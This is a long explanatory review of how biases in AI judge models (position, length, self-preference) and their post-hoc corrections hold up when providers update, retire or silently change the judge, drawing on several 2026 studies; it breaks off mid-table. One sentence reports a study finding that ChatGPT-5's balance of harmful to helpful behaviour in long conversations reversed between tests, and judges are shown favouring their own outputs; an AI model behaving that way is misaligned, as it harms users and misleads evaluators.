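# Do corrections for bias in AI judges still work after the judge model is updated?

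## AI judges, their biases, and what a correction remembers

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other systems, known as candidates. Developers use AI judges to rank chatbots on benchmarks and to supply reward signals in training, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. AI judges have systematic biases, and researchers have devised corrections, often by measuring one judge's biases and adjusting for them. But model providers replace their models every few months, and a correction fitted to the old judge may not suit the new one.

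The use of AI judges spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested them against people in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 expert-level human graders. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

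In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, then asks for three ways this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training, repeats a phrase about the money supply three times. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA-13B, writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, picks Vicuna's answer and calls it accurate, even though Vicuna gets the effect on interest rates backwards by claiming that they rise when the Fed buys bonds.

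In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and returns a score, which in MT-Bench is out of 10. Over the benchmark's 160 turns, GPT-4 gave LLaMA-13B an average of 2.61 and Vicuna-13B an average of 6.39. Scoring takes fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many candidates, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs. But the scale has no fixed reference point, so a new judge may be more severe and score everything lower than the old one did. Zheng and colleagues thought absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge changed, but they did not test this.

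### Three biases and their first measurements

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a preference for longer (or shorter) answers beyond what their quality justifies. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality justifies.

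Zheng and colleagues tested the judges of 2023 for all three biases. To test for position bias, they called GPT-3.5 twice on each first-turn question to get two answers of similar quality, then showed each pair to the judge in both orders. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items above the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it rated the padded version higher. To test for self-preference, they compared each judge's win rate for its own answers with the win rate humans gave the same answers.

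| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the first answer in both orders | Preferred the padded list | Own win rate, compared with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% | 25% higher |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% | not higher |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% | 10% higher |

Even GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, changed 35% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped positions. The test was hard, since people would also struggle to choose between some of these answers. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and its bias moved from the first position to the second, so it had partly been favoring the name "Assistant A".

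The self-preference figures are much weaker evidence. The judges also favoured some models other than themselves, there was little data, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the bias existed. They also noted that a controlled test would be difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality too.

The padded lists are an early example of a bias probe, a test pair that differs in only one feature, such as order or length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built a larger set of probes and ran them on five more recent judges. Each probe should end in a tie, so any preference counts as bias. The score is the share of verdicts for the answer the judge is suspected of favoring, minus the share for the other answer. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the judge favors the suspected answer and negative when it favors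 the other.

On answers padded to about 2.8 times their length, the scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The judges differ in direction as well as in size. (The largest bias in the study was none of the classic three. It was a liking for markdown formatting over plain prose, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76.)

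Soumik measured position bias of 0.04 or less for every judge, but the probes used pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had already found that their judges always returned a tie for identical answers, and the high flip rates of 2023 came from answers that were similar but different. Judges that score near zero on identical pairs could still have considerable position bias on close ones, so these scores are weak evidence for Soumik's suggestion that better instruction tuning has nearly eliminated the bias since 2023.

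### What a correction stores

A post-hoc correction adjusts the judge's verdicts, or the statistics computed from them, without changing the judge itself. A new prompt or a round of fine-tuning is a different kind of remedy, since it changes how the judge behaves. Post-hoc corrections can look very different from one another, but in a judge update, meaning any change of the model behind the judge, what matters most is what each one carries over from before the update.

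Some corrections contain no numbers estimated from a judge, so they carry nothing over when the judge is updated. One is the standard remedy for position bias, which is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues treated any disagreement as a tie. They also described a version that asks only once, with the order chosen at random, and relies on the bias averaging out over many comparisons.

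Other corrections consist largely of such numbers. To correct for length, an analyst can estimate how strongly the judge's verdicts depend on the difference in length between two answers, then remove that effect. Length-controlled win rates, which Soumik cites as a post-hoc correction, do this with a fitted length coefficient. For self-preference, the number might be an own-family offset, the amount by which the judge overrates outputs from its own model family. For pass-or-fail grading, it might be a pair of error rates, the rates at which the judge fails good outputs and passes bad ones. Each of these is a stored parameter, meaning a number estimated from one judge's past behaviour and reused to correct later scores.

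Suppose a judge gives its own family a win rate 10 points above the human figure, and the evaluation team subtracts 10 points. If the next judge overrates the family by only 4 points, the same subtraction leaves the family 6 points too low. The correction is now stale, meaning that its stored parameter no longer describes the judge. Soumik's length scores suggest a worse case. A team that fitted a length coefficient on Llama 3.3-70B and then moved to Claude Sonnet 4 would penalise long answers for a judge that already has a slight bias against them. Soumik measured both biases but did not try carrying a correction from one judge to the other, so this case is inferred from the arithmetic.

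Human labels stay valid after an update because they describe the outputs, so an answer that experts labelled wrong last year is still wrong after the judge changes. To correct for the new judge's bias, though, the team has to run it on the same outputs and recalculate its error rates. It can do this with its existing data if it kept the labelled outputs, but not if it kept only the two error rates it once computed from them.

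| What the correction keeps | Examples | What the kept material describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Asking in both orders; random order | – |
| Numbers estimated from the judge | Length coefficient; own-family offset; error rates | The old judge, on the outputs it graded |
| Human labels | Labelled outputs that a new judge can grade again | The outputs |

The table does not show which corrections survive an update, but it lets us ask what each one keeps from the old judge and whether that is still true of the new one. A stored number may still be right if the bias it describes happens not to change. Human labels lose some of their value once the candidates start to produce outputs unlike the ones that people labelled.

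### Four ways a judge changes

The mildest case is an upgrade that the team chooses, because it can pick the date and run both judges side by side, as OpenAI advises customers to do before they switch. Even then, the available settings and outputs can change along with the model. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and Soumik ran all five judges at 0.1. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and does not return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model found each piece of its output. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface (API), according to its *Model deprecations*. A length coefficient estimated at temperature 0.1 has no exact counterpart on models that don't accept a custom temperature, and a correction that reads log probabilities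 cannot run on GPT-6 Astra.

Often the team has to replace the judge because the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but warns that it may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. All of these periods are subject to exceptions for safety or compliance. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and Google promises at least two weeks' for previews. For stable models, Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access one month before that date.

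| Provider | Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | About 3½ months |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |

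Customers therefore don't always get the stated minimum notice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have half the notice that OpenAI's policy suggests for generally available models, and Google gave less than two weeks' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The notice period is the last chance to run the old judge on new material for a correction. Many teams would want to use that time to run it on an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled outputs that each judge version scores. After the shutdown, only saved verdicts remain. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement. The judges in the MT-Bench table show how complete that loss can be. Anthropic retired its Claude 1 models in November 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date of gpt-4-0314, a snapshot (frozen version) of GPT-4, and 23 October 2026 as the date set for gpt-4-0613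 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Soumik's results are much more recent, but one of the five judges, Claude Sonnet 4, has been unavailable since June 2026.

A judge can also change because the team calls it by an alias, a name that points to whichever model the provider currently prefers. OpenAI moved its chat-latest alias to a new snapshot four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026, while recommending other models for production use. Google emails customers two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias. One such alias, gemini-flash-latest, moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

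A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. A specific name can also become an alias later. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For an evaluation, this is arguably worse than a shutdown, because a redirected request returns a verdict from a different judge, while a request to a retired Claude model returns an error that somebody will notice.

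Finally, a model's behaviour can change under the same name without advance notice. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model's name stay the same, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". On 25 September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, without renaming either model, and advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations. When a provider doesn't report a change, customers have no notice period and no old judge to run alongside the new one. They can detect the change only by comparing new verdicts with ones they saved earlier, on an anchor set or a batch of bias probes.

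## How scores move when the judge version changes

To see how an update changes a judge, researchers have the old and new versions score the same outputs. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this with 348 machine learning research proposals. The proposals derive from conference submissions, so they come with human reviewers' scores and, in some cases, reviewer-verified flaws. The judges were three pairs of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody could alter those weights between runs, so a difference between old and new scores has to come from the version or from the randomness of sampling. Zhang and Yang wanted to test what they describe as a common planning assumption, that a newer judge will be harsher than the one it replaces.

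### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang write a judge's score as a formula:

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's set of assessments of one output, such as its soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w determine how much each assessment counts, and w · z is the weighted sum of the assessments. The offset b raises or lowers this sum by the same amount for every output. The function g turns the total into the score that the judge prints, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

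If only b changes, the origin of the scale shifts. The outputs keep the same order, and a single increasing function converts old scores into new ones. Re-estimating the stored severity offset can correct for this change.

If the relative weights change, so does the order of the scores. Suppose the old judge counts soundness twice and novelty once, and the new judge does the reverse. The old judge gives a total of 7 both to a proposal with 3 for soundness and 1 for novelty and to a proposal with 2 for soundness and 3 for novelty. The new judge gives them 5 and 8. A formula that takes only the old score can't turn a 7 into a 5 for one proposal and an 8 for the other. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, some increasing function converts old scores into new ones exactly. They also prove that if the new weights aren't any multiple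 of the old ones, every such function gets the order of at least one pair wrong, provided that the outputs are varied enough.

When g, the function that turns the judge's assessments into scores, flattens, nearly all proposals get the same score, even though the judge's assessments of them may still differ. Rescaling doesn't help, because equal scores remain equal after rescaling.

The model is a simplification. Nobody observes z directly, so the scores can show which kind of change took place but not which criterion gained or lost weight. The model also assumes that both versions assess an output in the same way and differ only in how they add up and report the assessments.

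### Three upgrades on the same proposals

The table gives the average shifts in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread. Rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of proposals under the two judge versions. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. The anchor set has 48 proposals, of which 12 are clean, 12 are flawed and 24 were neither selected nor altered to be clean or flawed. The main pool has 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral.

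| Upgrade | Average shift, anchor set | Average shift, main pool | Rank correlation | Top 30% that changed | Pairs tied under the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

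Updating Qwen mainly moves the zero point of its scores. The shift is almost the same on both sets, and the new version separates clean proposals from flawed ones better than the old one. Gemma's average shift is less certain. Its interval for the main pool runs from slightly lenient to clearly strict, and Zhang and Yang treat its direction as only suggestive.

Mistral did become more lenient, but it matters more that version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. At most 7% can have scored higher, so a team that shortlists the top 30% would have to choose most of its list by a tie-breaking rule.

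The collapse is odd because much of the judge still works. All 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked contained a readable score and a rationale specific to the proposal. When they asked only for a list of defects, version 3.2 found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones (an average of 8.75 against 8.0), whereas version 3.1 had found fewer (11.7 against 12.5). The failure was in the last step, turning the assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the spread of scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.94 for version 3.1 on the original prompt. Version 3.2's scores didn't collapse on 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with planted bugs. It was 0.79 SD more lenient than version 3.1 and separated good code from bad nearly as well. Testing the upgrade on code would therefore not have revealed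 the problem with proposals.

Some of the turnover in the table would have happened without an upgrade, because a judge that samples its answers doesn't rank proposals identically twice. Zhang and Yang measured this by having each judge score the pool a second time:

| Judge pair | Rank correlation with itself, old version | Rank correlation with itself, new version | Rank correlation between versions |
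|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

In all three pairs, scores from the two versions agree less with each other than repeated scores from either version do, so the upgrade changed the order of the proposals. The difference is small for Qwen. Mistral 3.1 was already a poor judge, and its successor's self-agreement of 0.76 doesn't show that the successor is a good one, since a judge that gives almost everything the same score will easily produce the same scores again.

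Zhang and Yang report that turnover exceeded this noise by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These figures come from a later analysis, in which turnover between versions ranged from 34% to 52%, so they can't be derived from the 37%, 39% and 59% above. Because turnover differs between the two analyses, the rank correlations are safer evidence. The later analysis also suggests that switching to another model family is usually worse than upgrading. Across twelve such switches among the six judges, 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed, and average scores moved by up to 1.6 SD.

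### Five version changes on a 1,000-point scale

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tests AI judges with methods that exam boards use to check human markers. Twelve judges scored 2,377 student essays, in most cases three times each, though one judge became unavailable partway through. Of these essays, 1,400 were in English and 977 were Portuguese practice pieces for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which marks essays from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models, and Sunkavalli measured the score shift within each pair on the Portuguese essays only.

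| Version change | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | 45 points more lenient | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 133 points harsher | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 19 points harsher | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
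| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points harsher | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

(Anyone who consults both papers should watch the signs. A positive shift means a stricter judge in Zhang and Yang's results and a more lenient one in Sunkavalli's.)

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, even after correcting for testing five pairs at once. The largest, 133 points, is about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. A school that marked one year group with Sonnet 4.5 and the next with Sonnet 4.6 would see a steep apparent fall in writing standards even if both groups wrote equally well.

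Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a judge becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with humans stays the same. The prediction failed because weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises larger disagreements more, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. The result for Llama was inconclusive. This pattern fits where each judge started relative to the human average. Nova went from 148 points below the average to 23 below, and its kappa rose. Sonnet 4.6 went from 56 below to 189 below, and its kappa fell. Llama went from 30 points above to 40 below, which left it about as far from the average as before.

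But whether a team notices the drift depends on which metric it tracks. Correlation is unaffected by any shift that applies equally to all essays, and it changed by no more than 0.03 in any pair. It rose slightly for Sonnet 4.6, so a team that tracked only correlation would have concluded that the judge had improved a little, even though the same update lowered the average essay score by 133 points.

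Suppose a team had added 148 points to every Nova Lite score to match the human average. After the move to Nova 2 Lite, the same offset would put the average essay 125 points too high, a bigger error than leaving the new judge uncorrected. This follows from the averages, but Sunkavalli did not test an old offset on a new judge.

These shifts can't be attributed to the model weights alone, because all twelve judges ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform and each comparison covers the weights together with the software that serves them. The human scores come from websites that mark practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the markers. This affects the measured gap between a judge and "the human standard", but not the gap between two judges. Temperature is a less likely cause of the shifts. When Sunkavalli rescored some essays at temperature 0 instead of 0.7, average scores moved by at most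 9 points for the eleven judges still available. Teams whose new judge no longer accepts a temperature setting therefore have less reason to worry about its effect on average severity.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

In the cases so far, somebody knew the judge had changed. The evidence is much weaker for cases where the model may have changed but its name stayed the same, mostly because other causes are hard to rule out.

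*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports the most extreme case. Liu built an agent that picks one of 11 strategies for answering a question, such as working step by step or looking for an analogy. GPT-4o compared each answer with a baseline, and the agent used a strategy more often after a win and less often after a loss. Liu then measured how much training on text tasks changed the agent's final mix of strategies on visual tasks. A score of 0 means no carry-over, and Liu treats anything above about 0.5 as substantial. In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.176. In June, the score was exactly 0 in all eight runs, although the protocol and the snapshot name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, were the same.

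Liu calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. There are at least two others. The requests went through api2d, a proxy that stands between the customer and OpenAI, so the fault may lie with the proxy. On 27 June Liu ran the experiment again under the same snapshot name through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect was back, at 1.254 over five runs. For the original explanation to hold, OpenAI would have had to change a dated snapshot and change it back within weeks, or serve different models to different customers under one name. (Liu describes a DMXAPI run of that date as an official API replication, but also lists the lack of an official replication as a limitation.)

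*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three third-party proxy services that claim to offer official models. Their behaviour was often inconsistent with the official versions, and some endpoints showed signs of serving a different model. This doesn't show that api2d served a different model, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

The zeros are suspicious because the agent chooses its strategies at random, so two training histories should almost never end in exactly the same mix unless the weights didn't move at all. Unusable replies from the judge could have kept the weights from moving. Liu excluded a separate GPT-4o result, in which preference and accuracy were both 0.0, as a data artifact. This doesn't prove that the June runs failed, but a broken pipeline is a possible explanation, along with a judge update and a faulty proxy.

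In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) nearly made a similar mistake but caught it. They sent a judge 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem, then sent exactly the same bytes again at least 24 hours later. The model name and all other recorded metadata were unchanged, but only 78 of the 100 rankings matched, short of the 99 they had required. They first called this "overnight drift".

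Then they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Batches from the same day agreed on a median of 80.5% of rankings, and batches from different days agreed on 80.0%, so what had looked like drift was noise between calls. A second round, over five days, gave 81.5% for the same day and 81.0% for different days. All four providers they tested showed this noise, with same-day agreement ranging from 74% to 88%.

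Matching a full ranking of ten is a strict test, because one swapped pair makes the whole ranking a mismatch. In the original replay, the top choice matched 95 times out of 100, and the order of individual pairs matched 98.6% of the time. The noise therefore matters much less to a team that only needs to know which of two answers won. Part of the noise may come from how busy the servers are. Zhu and Zhang found that disagreement between runs of a judge they hosted themselves rose from 1.3% to 10.8% when other requests ran alongside. They don't claim that server load explains the noise on commercial services, where customers can't observe the load.

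Providers label responses with system fingerprints, which are meant to identify the serving configuration, but these help little in separating noise from updates. OpenAI's responses carried 19 different fingerprints in a single day of testing. Responses with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than responses with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant, but 12% of its rankings still changed between runs.

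So comparing today's verdicts with last month's requires a baseline of verdicts repeated on the same day. Call-to-call noise as large as Zhu and Zhang measured wouldn't reduce eight strong effects to zero, but it could easily be mistaken for the effect of a small, unannounced update.

GPT models' results have also changed over time on tasks other than judging. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tested GPT models for 18 months on one fixed task, predicting an electronic property of materials. The largest deviation from a model's own average prediction error ranged from 9% to 43%, depending on the model. They trace the largest jump, for GPT-4o, to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart,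 and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same model name, but it was an alias, so OpenAI may have moved it to a new version.

None of these cases shows that a judge's weights changed while its snapshot name stayed the same, which would be difficult for an outsider to show. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that none publishes enough information for a customer to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the provider's safety documents. Customers can detect that a judge behaves differently, but they usually have to guess why.

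### Newer judges are not predictably harsher

Zhang and Yang also tested one upgrade between commercial snapshots, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and this one matched the popular expectation that newer judges are harsher. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter on the anchor set and 0.73 SD stricter on the main pool. Together with Sunkavalli's five pairs, that makes nine version changes. Four made the judge more lenient (Qwen 3.6, Mistral-Small 3.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite), four made it harsher (GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick), and the result for Gemma is unclear. We can't estimate the odds for the next release from nine hand-picked cases, but they are enough to show that newer judges aren't always harsher.

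Past updates in a model family don't predict the next one either. Sonnet became 45 points more lenient in one update and 133 points harsher in the next. The same update can also move scores in opposite directions on different tasks. On the English essays, Sonnet 4.6 scored below the human markers by an average of 18% of the score range, compared with 22% for Sonnet 4.5, so the newer version was slightly more lenient there. This reversal may not be stable, because the English severity rankings changed a good deal when Sunkavalli reworded the rubric. An update can also affect one task and not another. Qwen 3.6 was clearly more lenient than its predecessor on research proposals but showed no detectable shift on code.

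Zhang and Yang attribute the direction of the change to what the old judge got wrong. Qwen 3.5 had scored clean proposals too low, so a better judge raised the average, while Gemma 3 had scored flawed proposals too high, so a better judge lowered it. This is plausible for those two, but it assumes that the new version is an improvement. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored below the human average before their updates, and both moved further from it afterward.

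Accuracy is no more predictable than severity. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They used two fixed prompts, UMBRELA and EXAM. With UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly. With EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a set of questions about the query, and the grade is derived from that.

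| Judge, on the 2019 test set | Exact match with human grade, UMBRELA | Exact match with human grade, EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 55.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35.6% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.1% | 56.4% |

Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini made the judge much worse under one prompt and better under the other. Qwen's last two version changes both lowered accuracy under UMBRELA, while under EXAM accuracy fell sharply and then rose to a new high. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain these changes, because when Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash judges three times, the share of exact matches varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

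Some updates barely change a judge's accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), successive releases of the MiniMax models differed by no more than 0.022 in accuracy on pairwise comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. A team can't assume that its own update will be like this, though, and even a stable average doesn't show that a bias correction still works.

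### What an average shift leaves out

Gemma's shift on the main pool averages only 0.11 SD, but it varies widely between weak and strong proposals. Zhang and Yang split the pool into thirds by human reviewers' overall scores. The new judge was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. Adding 0.11 SD to every score to restore the old scale would leave the weakest third about 0.7 SD below their old scores and the strongest about 0.5 SD above theirs.

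A team may not want to restore the old scale. A better judge would be harder on weak work and kinder to strong work, and Gemma 4 tracked the reviewers' soundness scores best of the six open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A correction that made its scores look like Gemma 3's would lose that improvement. Human labels are a better target than the old judge's scores, although the old scores are convenient because the team already has them.

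A more flexible formula does little better than the average. Zhang and Yang used the whole pool to fit the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones, then checked how much of the variation in individual shifts it removed. The spread of those shifts fell from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma, a reduction of less than 8% in both cases.

That figure is better evidence for Gemma than for Qwen. When Zhang and Yang measured each proposal's shift twice, the two measurements correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Much of the shift that the formula did not explain for Qwen was therefore noise, which no conversion could predict. Gemma's differences were mostly real, and they reappeared when the team rescored 24 of the most affected proposals.

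Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual summary of each proposal to test whether differences in knowledge explained the gap between the versions' scores. The gap shrank by an average of 0.06 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Background facts that were not specific to the proposal reduced the gap at least as much, so any effect came from the extra text in the prompt. However, the summaries covered few of the flaws that reviewers had found, and facts chosen by an expert might work better.

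The written rationales suggest that the versions also assess proposals differently, which the formula s = g(w · z + b) doesn't allow for. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the old and new rationales wherever the score had changed by at least one point. In 46% of these cases for Qwen, the two versions had made essentially the same assessment but scored it differently. The share was 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No human checked the model's coding, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that much of the change in scores comes from different assessments and not just a relabelled scale.

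Average accuracy hides losses in the same way. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human relevance grades more often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but Yu and colleagues still found a regression rate of 5.7% under the UMBRELA prompt, counting cases where the old version matched the human grade exactly and the new one did not. The rate was 6.7% for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which brought a much larger improvement.

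These movements matter more than the mean to a team that acts on individual scores. With a pass mark of 6, scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 led to different accept-or-reject decisions on 33% of the proposals in the main pool. In their pre-deployment test, Zhang and Yang therefore check for collapsed scores and changed ranks before they consider adjusting the average.

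## How position, length and self-preference biases differ between releases

A bias correction depends on the judge's biases, which an update can change without changing the judge's average score. To see whether a bias has changed, researchers have to run the same test on both versions, and few have done this. Most published figures come from different tests, which can give widely different results even for a single judge.

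### Why measurements of position bias disagree

Three studies measured GPT-4o's position bias in different ways. On Soumik's pairs of identical answers, the bias was at most 0.04. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with the answers in both orders and found that GPT-4o's win rate for the first position was 4.5 percentage points away from 50%. But when Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers in 439 pairs, GPT-4o changed 26% of its verdicts.

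The small figures measure net preference for one position, while the large one is a flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the two answers trade places. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. In ten pairs it picks whichever answer is shown first, in another ten it picks whichever is shown second, and in the other 80 its verdict stays the same. Its net preference is zero, even though its flip rate is 20%.

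Soumik's results contain both patterns. The five judges that barely distinguished between identical answers also compared 400 pairs of real MT-Bench answers in both orders. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, which added ties on 8% of the pairs for Claude Sonnet 4, 17% for GPT-4o, and somewhere in between for the other three judges.

Norman and colleagues report both flip rates and net position preferences, but the two don't quite agree. If every verdict names a winner, a pair of answers judged in both orders gives each position one win when the verdict is consistent, and gives one position both wins when it flips. The first position's win rate can then differ from 50% by at most half the flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B, the flip rate on MT-Bench is 18.9%, which allows a net preference of about 9.5 points, but the reported figure is 19.2. Ties may be the reason, since neither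 position wins a tie. If so, a new judge that declares more ties would appear to have gained a position bias, which makes flip rates safer for comparing releases.

A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so flip rates can overstate the effect of order. Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the flip rate. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% on a repeat, so only 6 points are attributable to order. GPT-4o changed 26% after a swap and 5% on a repeat, a difference of 21 points.

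Flip rates can depend as much on the pairs being judged as on the judge. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b flipped 5% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 12% on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where judges had to pick the better of two summaries with no ties allowed, the same model flipped 24%, the lowest rate among four judges. The highest was 53%, for DeepSeek-V3.1. A team that measures flip rates on different pairs before and after an update will therefore learn very little about the update.

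### Position bias from one release to the next

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, by Yang, Hou and Yang, has the best evidence on consecutive releases of one model. They swapped the order of the two answers in each pair in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The four MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of their verdicts after the swap, and the newest release changed the most. With 419 pairs, rates in this range have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the four releases may not differ.

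Yang, Hou and Yang also found a much larger drop, from 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B to the MiniMax levels. Across their eight judges, the more accurate ones flipped less, with a correlation of −0.96. These results can help a team choose a judge, but they are weaker evidence about updates. The Qwen3 judges are different sizes of one generation, MiniMax is a different provider, and few updates would replace a 1.7-billion-parameter judge with a frontier model.

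Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including older and newer models from the same product lines, though they didn't set out to study updates. They ran all the judges within five weeks, on the same pairs and with the same prompt. Some releases between the older and newer models are missing.

| Older and newer judge | Net preference, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
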